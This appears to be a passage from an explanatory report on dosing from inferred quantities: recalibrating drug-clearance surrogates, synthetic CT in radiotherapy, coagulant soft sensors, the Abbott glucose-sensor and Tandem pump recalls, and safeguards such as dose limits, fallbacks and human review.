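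For each earlier hospital, the analyst needs the average from the surrogate, the average from references, and the sampling variances and covariance of the two. Nobody has to keep or share individual records. If dₖ is the surrogate's average minus the reference average in hospital k, then

ρ = average of dₖ

γ² = average of (dₖ − ρ)² − average sampling variance of dₖ

with γ² set to zero if the result is negative. The 95% interval for the new hospital is

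surrogate's average − ρ ± 1.96 √(s² + γ²)

where s is the standard error of the surrogate's average.

For example, suppose the surrogate's average errors in five earlier hospitals were −1.5, −0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 L/h, each based on 20 reference measurements. Then ρ is −0.5 and γ is about 0.66. In the new hospital, the surrogate's average for 1,000 patients is 6.5 L/h, and the ordinary interval runs from 6.46 to 6.54. The adjusted interval runs from 5.7 to 8.3, which contains the true average of 8 but is much too wide to choose a dose from. Twenty reference measurements in the new hospital would give an interval of about ±0.3.

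Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues at Meta tested the method on the share of toxic comments on 25 news sites. They compared intervals based on a language model's judgements with intervals based on human labels. At the 95% level, the two overlapped for 64% of sites without the adjustment and 96% with it. On average, the adjusted intervals were 1.3 times as wide as those from human labels, and the unadjusted ones were half as wide. In a set of long-running experiments, the adjustment raised overlap from 68% to 100% and relative width from 1.2 to 2.9. Overlap is a lenient test, since two intervals can overlap even when one of them misses the true value.

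In their simulations, when the relationship between proxy and outcome varied between places, intervals from prediction-powered inference with references from other places became less reliable as the number of people grew. This happened because the intervals narrowed while the bias stayed the same. The adjustment prevented this, although with only five simulated places the estimates of ρ and γ were unreliable. Repeatedly resampling the earlier places and recalculating both values helped. No adjustment of this kind can account for a new hospital that differs in a way the earlier ones did not.

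### Retraining or fine-tuning

With thousands of local cases, developers can change the model itself. Tranchellini and colleagues tested five strategies for doing this, counting fine-tuning and retraining as two forms of one strategy. They used neural networks that predict sepsis six hours ahead, with data from 216,536 stays in the three intensive care databases in their study of shifts.

| Strategy | What the developer does | Local stays at which it ranked first |
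|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Leaves the model unchanged | none |
| Fine-tuning | Updates only the last layers | none |
| Retraining | Updates all the weights, starting from the old ones | up to 8,000 |
| Domain adaptation | Trains on old and local data while making their internal features similar | 8,000 to 32,000 |
| Fusion | Trains on old and local data together | over 32,000, by AUROC |
| Local training | Starts again with local data only | over 32,000, by precision and recall |

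AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The ranks are averages over three kinds of network and four pairs of databases. One version of domain adaptation added the MMD between the two hospitals' features to the training error, so the network learned features with similar distributions at both hospitals.

A model trained only on a small amount of local data can do worse than one trained elsewhere. One kind of network scored 0.676 on Swiss patients after training only on Boston patients. When trained from scratch on Swiss data instead, it scored 0.567 with about 1,200 stays and 0.748 with about 24,000.

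Fine-tuning was consistently worse than the alternatives, although it is the usual choice in published research. This is probably because it keeps the early layers, which combine the raw measurements in ways that suited the first hospital. If a measurement has a different meaning in the second hospital, the last layers may be unable to recover it. But the comparison somewhat favoured retraining, because the researchers added safeguards to retraining to prevent overfitting and changed little in fine-tuning. They also didn't test newer forms of fine-tuning.

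The result doesn't contradict the gains Maurel and colleagues reported from fine-tuning their tacrolimus networks, because they used "fine-tuning" for any continued training on real patients, not only for updating the last layers.

In dosing too, the best strategy probably depends on the amount of local data, but the specific ranking of strategies may not apply. AUROC measures only whether patients with sepsis get higher scores than others, so adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged. In the clearance example, dosing at the new hospital requires adding 1.5 L/h to every estimate, and AUROC would be the same whether or not a strategy made that correction.

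The amounts of data also differ. Researchers can work out who had sepsis from ordinary records, while a full tacrolimus profile takes around ten blood samples. Even the smallest local sepsis training set had about 1,200 stays, and the developers appear to have used a further full-sized validation set to choose between versions of each network. A hospital with 20 profiles can estimate an offset and perhaps a slope, but that is far too little data to retrain a network safely without strong restrictions.

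### Choosing whom to measure

Reference measurements from unrepresentative patients can make a working surrogate worse. Suppose doctors in the original hospital order full profiles only for the sickest sixth of patients, whose failing kidneys keep their clearance below 4 L/h. Because of shrinkage, the surrogate overestimates these patients' clearance by 0.76 L/h on average. If the hospital subtracts 0.76 L/h from everyone's estimate, the sickest patients get better doses, but doses across the hospital become 15% too low on average. More references from the same kind of patient would make the offset more precise, but it would still be wrong for the hospital as a whole.

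Choosing patients at random avoids this. The hospital can also measure a larger share of a high-risk group if it weights each group's average error by the group's size. Suppose it has 20 burns patients and 180 others, and measures ten of each. The surrogate's average error is 3 L/h in the burns patients and 0.5 L/h in the others. Averaging the 20 errors equally gives an offset of 1.75 L/h, but weighting by group size gives the correct average, 0.75 L/h. Separate offsets would be better still, since neither value suits both groups.

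Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues include a similar weighting in one version of prediction-powered inference, giving more weight to reference patients who resemble the new group. The weighting can correct for differences in recorded characteristics, but not for a doctor's decision to order a test because the patient looked unwell, if nobody recorded how the patient looked.

The measurement itself can also exclude patients from the reference group. In the tobramycin study, the simple two-level method could not use samples below the assay's detection limit, which made 14 of the 70 courses unusable. Patients who eliminate the drug quickly are the most likely to have such low levels, so a hospital that recalibrated on the remaining courses would underrepresent them. Bayesian software can keep these patients by using the probability that a level falls below the limit.

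Choosing patients deliberately is safer when the choice depends only on the surrogate's inputs. To estimate a slope, a hospital could choose ten patients with readings two standard deviations below the average and ten with readings two above. This would halve the slope's standard error compared with 20 random patients, from about 0.22 to 0.11 in the clearance example. But it would leave the middle of the range unchecked, so the hospital should also measure a few patients there in case the true relationship is curved.

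## What happens when radiation and water-treatment doses rest on inferred quantities?

A hospital can check an estimate of drug exposure only after the patient has taken the drug. Radiotherapy staff, however, can take a reference measurement before the first treatment, and water engineers can test several doses on the same water. These checks take time and staff, so both fields have begun to replace them with learned models that predict their results.

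### Electron density from an MRI scan

Radiotherapy planning software uses the electron density of the tissue along each beam to calculate the dose that each part of the body will receive. A CT scan supplies this in Hounsfield units (HU), which run from −1000 for air through 0 for water to 1000 or more for the densest bone. Doctors can see many tumours better on MRI, so patients often have both scans, which staff must then align. A synthetic CT is a CT image that a network estimates from the MRI, so the patient does not need a separate CT scan. Electron density is the hidden quantity, the MRI signal is the proxy, and a real CT is the reference measurement.

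The MRI signal comes mainly from hydrogen in water and fat, and it also depends on the scanner's settings. *Innovative approaches in precision radiation oncology*, a review, notes that the signal has no one-to-one relationship with electron density. Air contains almost no hydrogen, and the signal from dense bone fades before most scans can record it, so both look dark. MRI researchers call this kind of ambiguity degeneracy. The network has to distinguish bone from air by shape and position. A dark ring around the brain is usually skull, and a dark pocket behind the nose is usually air. This works as long as the patient's anatomy resembles that of the training patients.

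### From a density error to a dose error

A photon beam weakens gradually. If we ignore scattered radiation, the dose at a point is proportional to

e^(−μL), with L = Σ ρᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the thickness of each tissue the beam has crossed and ρᵢ is its electron density relative to water. For a common type of beam, μ is about 0.04 per centimetre. Protons instead slow down and stop, and they deposit most of their energy just before they do. A beam that would travel a distance R in water stops where

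Σ sᵢdᵢ = R

where sᵢ is how strongly each tissue slows protons compared with water.

Suppose the network mistakes 1 cm of air for dense bone, which counts as about 1.7 cm of water. With a photon beam, the software underestimates the dose behind the cavity by about 7% and strengthens the beam to compensate, so the patient gets about 7% too much from that beam. If the plan has nine equal beams and only one crosses the cavity, the total error is less than 1%.

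For protons, the software adds enough energy to cross 1.7 cm of water that isn't there, so the beam overshoots the tumour by that distance. If the network makes the opposite mistake, the beam stops 1.7 cm short, and the far side of the tumour gets almost no dose from it. Real errors are usually smaller. The same review reports a typical dose deviation of about 1% for photons, but proton range shifts of up to 5.6 mm in liver cancer and 7.5 mm in prostate cancer.

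### Results from several hospitals

Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues (2026), in *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy*, report on a competition that used 890 pairs of MRI and CT scans from European university hospitals. The scans covered the head and neck, the chest and the abdomen. The organisers planned each treatment on the real CT, recalculated the same plan on the synthetic one, and compared the two doses point by point with the gamma index:

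γ = minimum of √[ (distance / 2 mm)² + (dose difference / 2%)² ]

The minimum is over all nearby points in the reference plan. A point passes if γ is at most 1, so a small shift in position counts as agreement even where the dose changes steeply.

| Method | Mean image error (HU) | Photon points passing | Proton points passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 1st of 12 | 65 | 98.3% | 84.0% |
| Ranked 6th | 83 | 98.1% | 79.2% |
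| Ranked 12th | 146 | 82.5% | 55.2% |
| Whole body assumed to be water | 309 | 78.1% | 59.6% |

The leading methods have good photon results, though treating the whole body as water also gives a pass at 78% of points. The proton results are much worse, but they probably exaggerate the clinical problem. The organisers did not use robust optimisation, in which planners choose beams that still cover the tumour if the proton range is slightly off. They also had to warp each real CT to match the MRI, and any remaining mismatch counted as an error.

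The last-ranked method had less than half the image error of the water body, yet it did worse for protons. One possible reason is that image error ignores whether a value is too high or too low, while proton range depends on the sum of the values along the path. If every point along 10 cm of tissue is 50 HU too high, the calculated range is off by about 5 mm. If half the points are 50 HU too high and half are 50 HU too low, the image error is the same, but the errors cancel along the path and the range is correct. Rogowski and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between image error and dose agreement in MRI-based images. A developer who selects a network by image error alone may therefore choose one that gives less accurate doses.

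Accuracy also varied between hospitals. Head and neck images from one hospital gave significantly worse results than those from two others, for both photons and protons. The researchers could not separate the effects of scanner settings, image quality and patient mix.

Products already on sale vary too. Cusumano, Maspero and colleagues (2026), in *Standardizing MRI-only radiotherapy commissioning*, tested four licensed products on 32 patients from two centres. Photon doses stayed within 3% of those from the real CT in the pelvis and within 4% in the brain. A plan was acceptable if the dose differences were below 2% and 95% of points passed the gamma test. 37 of 43 pelvic plans and 30 of 39 brain plans met this standard, so nearly one in five plans failed.

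Aljaafari, Speight and colleagues (2025) tested one of the same four products in a single hospital and found mean differences below 0.4% in the brain (*Clinical validation of using a commercial synthetic-computed tomography solution*). The two results are compatible, because the mean can be small even when errors in individual patients are larger.

### Implants, open skulls and a changed scanner

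*Widening MR-only radiotherapy to patients with hip implants* points out that most studies exclude patients with metal implants, image artefacts or uncommon anatomy. The reported accuracy is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in these patients.

Lee, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic CT artifacts in MR‐only brain radiotherapy*, describe errors in 25 brain cases at an American hospital. All the patients also had a real CT, which doctors used for treatment. In 16 cases, the synthetic CT software confused air with bone near the sinuses or underestimated the skull's density. Five patients had previously had surgery in the area, and in two of them the software labelled a surgical mesh as bone and the real bone beside it as air. In another case, a badly placed receiver coil weakened the signal at the back of the head, and the software labelled parts of the skin and skull as air. The MRI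 had looked acceptable, so a radiologist's approval of the scan would not have caught the error.

That software matched patients to an atlas of normal anatomy and was not a neural network. Lee and colleagues expect many of the problems to persist with newer methods, and a clinic in Zurich has seen a similar one. Nella, Tanadini-Lang and Dal Bello (2025), in *Clinical implementation of patient-specific quality assurance for synthetic computed tomography*, report that the synthetic CT showed a closed skull where surgeons had left part of it open.

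A new coil, a repaired scanner or a software update can change the MRI signal that a given tissue produces, which is called measurement shift. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing synthetic and real CTs again after any such change. *MRI-to-CT synthesis using drifting models* (2026) leaves testing on other scanners and at other institutions to future work.

### Checks before and during treatment

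Villegas, Dal Bello and colleagues (2024) named the lack of agreement on how to test these products as the main obstacle to their wider use. Hospitals have meanwhile developed their own checks. The Zurich clinic excludes patients with hip implants or open skulls, among others, and gives them a real CT. For everyone else, it recalculates the plan on a simpler body and compares the mean dose to the target:

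1. In every patient, a script replaces the whole body with water. Bone weakens the beam more than water does, so the recalculated dose should be slightly higher. The clinic accepts a difference between −1% and +4%.
2. In doubtful pelvic cases, staff can outline air, fat, soft tissue and bone by hand and give each a fixed density. This takes longer but allows a narrower limit of ±2%.
3. If doubt remains, the patient has a real CT.

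Nella and colleagues say the water check is suitable only for detecting large errors. If a correct synthetic CT would give a difference of +2%, errors of up to 2% in one direction and 3% in the other would still pass. A check that relies on the same proxy as the model has the same limits. The second check was not available for the brain because staff, like the model, could not clearly tell air from bone on the MRI.

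Proton planning needs a local check because a misplaced air pocket can matter more than the average dose. *Recent advances in applying machine learning to proton radiotherapy* describes a tool from St. Jude Children's Research Hospital that uses a template built from the training patients to find areas wrong by more than 100 HU. Such a template could miss the closed skull in Zurich because it looks normal.

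*A Review of the Australian MRI Linac Program* describes using a panel behind the patient to record the radiation that comes out during treatment. This method doesn't depend on the MRI, but it gives a result only once treatment has begun.

### How much coagulant does the water need?

Fine particles in river water usually carry a negative charge and repel each other, so they stay suspended. Treatment plants add a coagulant, typically an aluminium or iron salt, which neutralises the charge and lets the particles clump together and settle. With too little coagulant, cloudy water reaches the filters and may carry microbes through them. Too much wastes chemicals and can give the particles a positive charge, so they repel each other again.

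The hidden quantity is the coagulant dose the water needs. Its proxies include turbidity (cloudiness), dissolved organic matter, which also uses up coagulant, and pH and temperature, which affect the reactions. The reference measurement is a jar test, in which a technician adds different doses to beakers of the same water, stirs them, lets them settle and compares the results. Pradana, Salsabila and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Neural Network Backpropagation for Real-Time Coagulant Dose Prediction* that finding an effective dose takes almost six hours, which is too slow when the incoming water is changing. Many engineers have therefore trained models called soft sensors to estimate the dose from continuous readings.

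### Learning from operators' past doses

One approach trains a network to predict the dose that operators chose, which is not always the dose the water needed. If operators habitually add 20% extra to be safe, a network that matches their records perfectly will include the extra 20% in its predictions. The review *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal* describes a study by Kim and colleagues that addressed this. Their network estimated the dose from eight readings, and they then examined how the turbidity of the settled water would respond if the plant cut that dose by 5% to 20%.

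The other approach predicts settled turbidity from the raw water and the dose, so software can look for the smallest dose that meets the plant's limit. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Settled Water Turbidity for Optimizing Alum Dosage* did this with 7,975 hourly records from one plant in 2024. The inputs were raw turbidity, pH, conductivity and the dose of alum, an aluminium salt.

Confounding can mislead a model trained on a water plant's records, as it can in drug dosing. Suppose that on half the days the river carries more organic matter and needs 40 mg/L of alum instead of 20, but the plant's recorded readings are the same. Skilled operators give the right dose every day, so the settled water always has a turbidity of 1 unit. In the records, 40 mg/L then appears to work no better than 20. Software that used the model to find the cheapest adequate dose would choose 20 mg/L every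 day, and the water would be cloudy on the days that needed 40.

In a dissertation, Alansari trained a network on water mixed in the laboratory to avoid relying on operators' choices. The network predicted turbidity removal at 11 real plants to within 1.4%. If that means percentage points, the error is large relative to the turbidity that remains. With raw water at 20 units and a predicted removal of 98%, the filtered water could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.68 units.

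### Storms and new sources

A storm can raise turbidity within hours to levels that never occurred in the training data, leaving the model's estimates without support. Testing may not reveal how wrong those estimates are. In the study of 2024 records, the developers sensibly trained on the first 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but that test covers only about the last ten weeks of the year.

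A change of source can cause an error even when every reading is ordinary. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the dose needed in mg/L is

0.5 × turbidity + 6 × organic carbon

River water with a turbidity of 20 and 2 mg/L of organic carbon needs a dose of 22 mg/L. If the plant switches to a reservoir with the same turbidity but 5 mg/L of organic carbon, it needs 40 mg/L. A model that had learned only from turbidity in the river would still give 22 mg/L. Organic carbon is the missing input, as muscle mass is when kidney function is estimated from creatinine.

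*Advanced Model* (2025) describes Australian software that predicts raw-water quality from weather information, so that the utility can choose its best source before a storm. At the Nepean plant, equations based on turbidity and colour let operators set doses quickly when the water changed, which matters because the water may change again before a jar test is finished.

### What the savings show

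Plants usually report results as savings. In on-site tests, the system in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* (2025) reduced coagulant use by 33.7% and the energy used for the slow stirring that forms clumps by 81.4%. The review *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* cites a network that cut annual coagulant use by 11.7% at an industrial desalination plant.

These figures depend heavily on how high the old doses were. The same review describes an algorithm that involved no machine learning, yet used 85% to 90% less of another chemical, antiscalant, than the supplier recommended. A large saving may therefore mean only that the plant had been adding far too much. To show that a model estimates demand well, a plant would also have to report the turbidity of its treated water, particularly during storms.

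### When an adaptive model learns from a faulty sensor

Because river water keeps changing, engineers often let a soft sensor update itself. In the simplest version, the software adds an offset b to its prediction of settled turbidity and adjusts it after every reading:

b → b + α(y − ŷ)

Here y is the measured turbidity, ŷ is the prediction including the current offset, and α sets how fast the offset adjusts. After n readings, the offset has absorbed a share 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ of any lasting change. With hourly readings and α = 0.1, it absorbs half in about 7 hours and 90% in about 22. With α = 0.01, it takes about three days to absorb half and ten days to absorb 90%, which is too slow to correct for a storm.

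The software learns a sensor fault at the same speed. Suppose the meter starts to read 0.5 units too low. The software estimates that the water needs less coagulant and lowers the dose until the meter again shows the target of 1 unit, although the true turbidity is 1.5. Its predictions now match the meter, so its recorded error is small. If the meter reads too high instead, the software adds coagulant. If the dose passes the point at which particles start to repel each other again, the water gets cloudier and the software adds still more.

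Water in a treatment plant may take hours to travel from the dosing point to the meter, so the software has to pair each reading with the dose from hours earlier. If during a storm it uses the current dose instead, it learns a false relationship.

An engineer can limit these errors by capping each change in dose and requiring a laboratory measurement of turbidity before a large update. Running the original model alongside the adaptive one also helps, because operators can check the meter when the gap between the two grows. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* similarly recommends that software make limited changes while operators keep the larger decisions.

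### Which differences from drug dosing matter?

| | Radiotherapy from MRI | Coagulant | Tacrolimus |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an error shows | Perhaps years later, or never | Within hours | At the next blood test, often within days |
| Reference check | CT scan before treatment | Jar tests, up to about six hours | Around ten blood samples over 12 or 24 hours |
| Room for error | About 2% for photons, a few millimetres for protons | Often wide in calm weather, narrower in storms | About 20% |

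Radiotherapy differs from drug dosing mainly in its lack of feedback. A doctor who gives too much tacrolimus will usually see it in the next trough measurement. A density error in a radiotherapy plan repeats at every session, and nobody routinely measures the dose inside the tumour. Over 30 sessions of 2 Gy (the unit of absorbed dose), an error of 3% adds up to 1.8 Gy. Clinicians therefore have to check the density before treatment starts, and a CT is quick compared with weeks of treatment. For a patient with an implant or unusual anatomy, there is little reason to rely on a synthetic CT instead.

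Unlike drug dosing, both fields can also make comparisons under identical conditions. In a jar test, operators try several doses on the same water, and planning software can run the same beams through a real and a synthetic CT. Engineers who train models only on operators' records lose this advantage. They could recover some of it by adding jar test results to the training data, especially from storms, when the records are sparsest and operators have the least time for jar tests.

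## How do wrong estimates harm patients, and what limits the harm?

A wrong estimate harms a patient only if it leads to a dose far enough from the right one and nobody corrects the dose in time. The risk depends on how large the error is, how far apart the effective and toxic doses are, how fast harm develops, and how likely someone is to notice.

In the clearance example, an error of 1.5 L/h left one patient's exposure 19% too low and another's 75% too high. Patients can tolerate up to double the target exposure for some common antibiotics, so neither error may matter much with those drugs. For tacrolimus, specialists accept exposures within about 20% of the target, and a 75% excess could damage the kidneys.

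Time gives people a chance to catch the mistake. If each check reveals the error with probability p, and n checks take place before the injury, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each blood test has a 70% chance of catching a wrong estimate, the chance that three tests all miss it is 2.7%. This assumes the tests are independent. If every check uses the same faulty sensor, a hundred readings may be no more informative than one.

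### Falsely low glucose readings

A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor that people with diabetes wear for up to about two weeks. It measures an electric current from a chemical reaction in the fluid under the skin and converts that current to an estimate of blood glucose. The reference measurement comes from a drop of blood tested in a glucose meter.

In November 2025, Abbott began recalling certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they gave readings below the true level. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The count on 14 November had been 736 injuries and seven deaths, according to Fox Business' *7 deaths linked to faulty blood glucose monitors*.

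Abbott attributed these readings to a fault on one production line, and no one is known to have traced them to a learned model. If Abbott is right, the hardware caused measurement shift, meaning that the same glucose level produced a different signal. The case is still relevant to learned surrogates, because a user who sees a plausible but wrong number can't tell what caused it.

The path to injury is short. Many people with diabetes correct high glucose with

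extra insulin = (glucose − target) / sensitivity

where sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers their glucose. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL, the sensitivity is 50 and the true glucose is 250. The person needs 2.8 units. If the sensor reads 130, the formula gives 0.4 units, and the person may reasonably take none. The FDA notice lists skipped or delayed insulin among the likely mistakes, along with eating too much carbohydrate, which raises glucose further.

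Users were also unlikely to notice the error. Abbott sells these sensors to replace routine blood glucose tests in most treatment decisions, so many users no longer take the reference measurement that would reveal it. The recall advice is to check with a meter when a reading doesn't match symptoms or expectations, but a reading of 130 looks ordinary, and someone whose glucose has been high for days may have stopped noticing the symptoms. A falsely low reading can also stop the sensor's high-glucose alarm from sounding.

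A pump connected to the sensor could repeat the error automatically. Tandem Diabetes Care, which makes insulin pumps, describes an algorithm that adjusts insulin every five minutes based on predicted glucose. If the sensor read falsely low, such a pump would keep giving too little insulin.

The counts don't give a rate of injury. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 3 million sensors were affected, but not all of them gave wrong readings, and some had probably never been used. About 60 of the more than 700 injuries reported by then, and none of the deaths, occurred in the United States. Manufacturers also report injuries that a device may have caused, even without proof, while other injuries go unreported.

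### A safeguard that stopped insulin

The second recall concerns insulin pumps, which deliver insulin through a thin tube that can kink or clog. The pumps infer a blockage from indirect signs, such as a rise in pressure. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a report of the agency's recall announcement, certain Tandem Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages and stopped delivering insulin. Delivery resumed only when the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), which copies the FDA's database entry, describes the same fault and lists the recall under the agency's most serious classification.

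This is not known to be a learned-model failure either. Ordinary programmed rules can infer a blockage, and they can infer it wrongly.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose an insulin pump's tube blocks on one day in 100, and the pump detects every blockage but also gives a false alarm on 3% of the other days. Only about a quarter of its alarms are real. Because the pump also stops the insulin at each alarm, the false ones interrupt a working treatment rather than just being a nuisance.

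Stopping insulin delivery can be the right response to a real blockage, since insulin trapped behind it might otherwise enter the body all at once when the tube clears. Stopping is much less safe as a general default because pumps use rapid-acting insulin. A person with type 1 diabetes who loses the supply at midnight has little left by morning and can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Stopping is usually the safer error for an opioid pump, because too much opioid can stop a patient's breathing.

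An earlier problem with the same pump had a similar cause. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* explains that the Mobi's software could wrongly detect a failure in the small motor that vibrates to alert the user. This could stop insulin delivery and cut the connection to the glucose sensor, according to Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction*. Tandem had received four reports of serious injury and none of death, among more than 17,700 affected pumps. A self-check can therefore add a new way to fail, so developers need to test it as carefully as the function it protects.

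### Dosing when too much and too little cost different amounts

Software usually calculates the dose from the surrogate's estimate, which is a mean. Using the mean is the best choice only if an overdose and an underdose of the same size do equal harm.

Suppose each milligram too little costs c_u and each milligram too much costs c_o, in whatever unit measures harm. If the dose the patient needs is D, which is uncertain, and the software gives d, the expected cost is

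c_u × E[max(D − d, 0)] + c_o × E[max(d − D, 0)]

Raising the dose by one milligram costs c_o if the patient already had enough, and saves c_u if not. At the best dose these balance:

c_o × P(D ≤ d) = c_u × P(D > d)

so that

P(D ≤ d) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The best dose is therefore a quantile of the distribution of needed doses. If an overdose is four times as harmful as an underdose of the same size, the best dose is the 20th percentile, which is too high for one patient in five. The best dose rises to the 80th percentile if the underdose is four times as harmful, as it might be for an antibiotic in severe sepsis.

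In the original hospital of the clearance example, take a patient with a reading of 5 L/h. The dose needed has a mean of 2,500 mg and a standard deviation of 354 mg. With overdosing four times as costly, the best dose is

2,500 − 0.84 × 354 ≈ 2,200 mg

If each milligram of underdosing counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm falls from about 705 units at the mean dose to 495, a reduction of 30%. Clinicians don't need to know precisely how much more harmful overdosing is than underdosing, since a ratio of 2 would give a dose of about 2,350 mg and a ratio of 9 about 2,050 mg.

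Patients in the new hospital with a reading of 8 need 4,000 mg on average, but the software calculates a mean of 3,250 mg.

| Rule | Dose | Chance the dose is too high | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile of the true distribution | 3,700 mg | 20% | 495 |
| Mean of the surrogate's distribution | 3,250 mg | 1.7% | 760 |
| 20th percentile of the surrogate's distribution | 2,950 mg | 0.2% | 1,050 |

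The cautious rule gives the worst result, because it lowers a dose that is already too low.

A wrong estimate of the spread also harms patients. The 95% intervals of Maurel and colleagues' dose-shift model contained the true exposure for only 46% of simulated patients at a new dose. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, the model's stated spread would be less than a third of the real one, and a dose meant to be too high for 20% of patients would be too high for about 40%. Before software uses a model's quantiles, developers therefore have to check that the model's stated uncertainty is accurate for the patients who will receive the dose.

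The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the error. But slightly low glucose may cause only hunger, while very low glucose can cause a seizure, so harm can rise much faster as glucose falls further. The analyst can still find the dose with the lowest expected harm, but that dose is no longer a simple quantile, and it depends even more on the probability of rare, large errors.

### Limits on the dose

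The simplest safeguard is a limit on the dose or on how much the software can change it. Suppose a hospital lets the software change the standard 2,500 mg dose by at most 25%. If a faulty instrument reads 15 for a patient whose clearance is 5, the surrogate estimates a clearance of 10 and recommends 5,000 mg, which would produce twice the target exposure. The limit caps the dose at 3,125 mg, so exposure is 25% above the target.

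The same limit can harm a patient who really is unusual. A patient with a clearance of 2 L/h needs 1,000 mg. The surrogate recommends 1,750 mg, and the limit raises this to 1,875 mg, which increases exposure from 75% to 88% above target. Limiting each change instead of the total would let doctors reach 1,000 mg in four steps, with a blood test between steps. This works for a drug that causes harm over weeks, but not for one that can injure a patient on the first day.

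Dose limits also help only if staff use them. In a controlled trial published in 2005, Rothschild and colleagues tested infusion pumps with built-in dose limits in cardiac surgery patients. They found no significant reduction in serious medication errors, and staff had bypassed the drug library, which holds the limits, in about a quarter of infusions. Newer pumps may make the library harder to bypass. Restricting a dose search to well-supported doses is another kind of limit, and it too can exclude the dose an unusual patient needs.

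### A second proxy or a confirming measurement

A second proxy is valuable when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose two proxies are each badly wrong in 5% of patients. Both will be badly wrong in one patient in 400 if their errors are independent, but in one in 50 if one proxy fails in 40% of the cases where the other does.

A second Libre sensor from the same production line would be a poor check on the first. A blood glucose meter would be a better one because it uses a different sample and a different instrument. When two proxies disagree, as creatinine and cystatin C can, the doctor can choose the dose that would do less harm if wrong, then take a reference measurement.

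Hospitals can also require a reference measurement before any large change of dose. In the original hospital, only about 8% of the surrogate's doses differ from the standard 2,500 mg by more than 25%, so the rule adds little work. In the new hospital, 64% do, so the rule produces more measurements when the surrogate has become unreliable, and staff would soon see that its estimates run low.

It works less well in the hospital whose assay reads 3 L/h too low and so hides the difference between patients. There, as in the original hospital, only 8% of the recommended doses would trigger a measurement. Each of those measurements would show an error of about 3 L/h, enough to reveal the problem, but the other 92% of patients would already be receiving too little of the drug.

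A rule that required confirmation only before large doses would also have missed a common danger in the Libre recall, where the harmful decision was often to skip insulin. Someone with type 1 diabetes could instead confirm with a meter before skipping a dose, or at fixed times whatever the sensor shows. Checking at fixed times is less convenient, but it can catch a faulty reading that looks normal.

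### Returning to a simple rule

Software that detects a problem can switch to a simpler method of dosing, and users can also make the switch themselves. According to an FDA record of a recall of 85 units of Tandem's Control-IQ+ software, users were told to turn off the automatic adjustment at once and keep using the pump, which then delivers insulin on a programmed schedule. A wrong prediction can't change the dose on this schedule, though the pump also stops responding when glucose rises or falls.

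A simple rule can be wrong for the same reason as the complicated one. In the new hospital, the surrogate leaves a patient whose clearance and reading are both 8 at 19% below target. If a detector flagged the readings and the software returned to the standard 2,500 mg, that patient would be 38% below target, because the standard dose also suits the old hospital's patients. A fallback has to suit the patients who will receive it, and someone has to keep it up to date. A pump user's programmed schedule, for example, needs updating after a large change in weight or diet.

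How long a fallback lasts also affects how much harm a wrong estimate can do. In a trial published in 2013, Bergenstal and colleagues tested a pump in 247 people with type 1 diabetes that stopped insulin when the sensor showed glucose below a set threshold, for up to two hours if the user did not respond. Compared with a pump and sensor without this feature, it cut exposure to low glucose at night by 38% without raising average glucose. The two-hour limit would also have reduced the harm from a falsely low reading. The recalled Mobi pumps had no such limit after a false blockage alarm, so a sleeping user could go without insulin until morning.

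### Relying on a person to catch the error

Many hospitals rely on a doctor or pharmacist to review the recommended dose. Reviewers catch errors, especially absurd ones, but they often defer to the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

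Jabbour and colleagues, also in 2023, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Their accuracy was 73% without a model. An ordinary model raised it by about 3 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Pictures showing what the biased model relied on did not significantly help. Both experiments concern diagnosis, and clinicians may take more care with real patients. But a wrong dose is often harder to spot than a wrong reading of an image, because the reviewer may have nothing to compare it with.

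A reviewer who sees only a clearance of 6.5 L/h can tell whether that value is possible but not whether it is correct. The reviewer can check the estimate better with the previous drug level, the level the software expected and the level the laboratory measured. Writing down a dose before seeing the recommendation may also help, though a busy ward may not have time for it.

The Mobi recall shows the same dependence outside hospitals, because the user had to notice the alarm, acknowledge it and restart the pump. Someone who has had several false alarms in a week is likely to respond more slowly to the next one, even if it is real.

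### The US rules

American law exempts some software for clinicians from device regulation. To qualify, the software must support a professional's decision instead of replacing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses a medical image or a signal, such as a series of continuous glucose readings, still counts as a device. A program that calculates a dose from a laboratory result and a published equation may therefore be exempt, but one that estimates blood pressure from a light signal for clinical use is not.

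In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software. The earlier version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This matters for dosing because dosing programs typically return a single number, though it is less clear that one dose is ever the only appropriate option.

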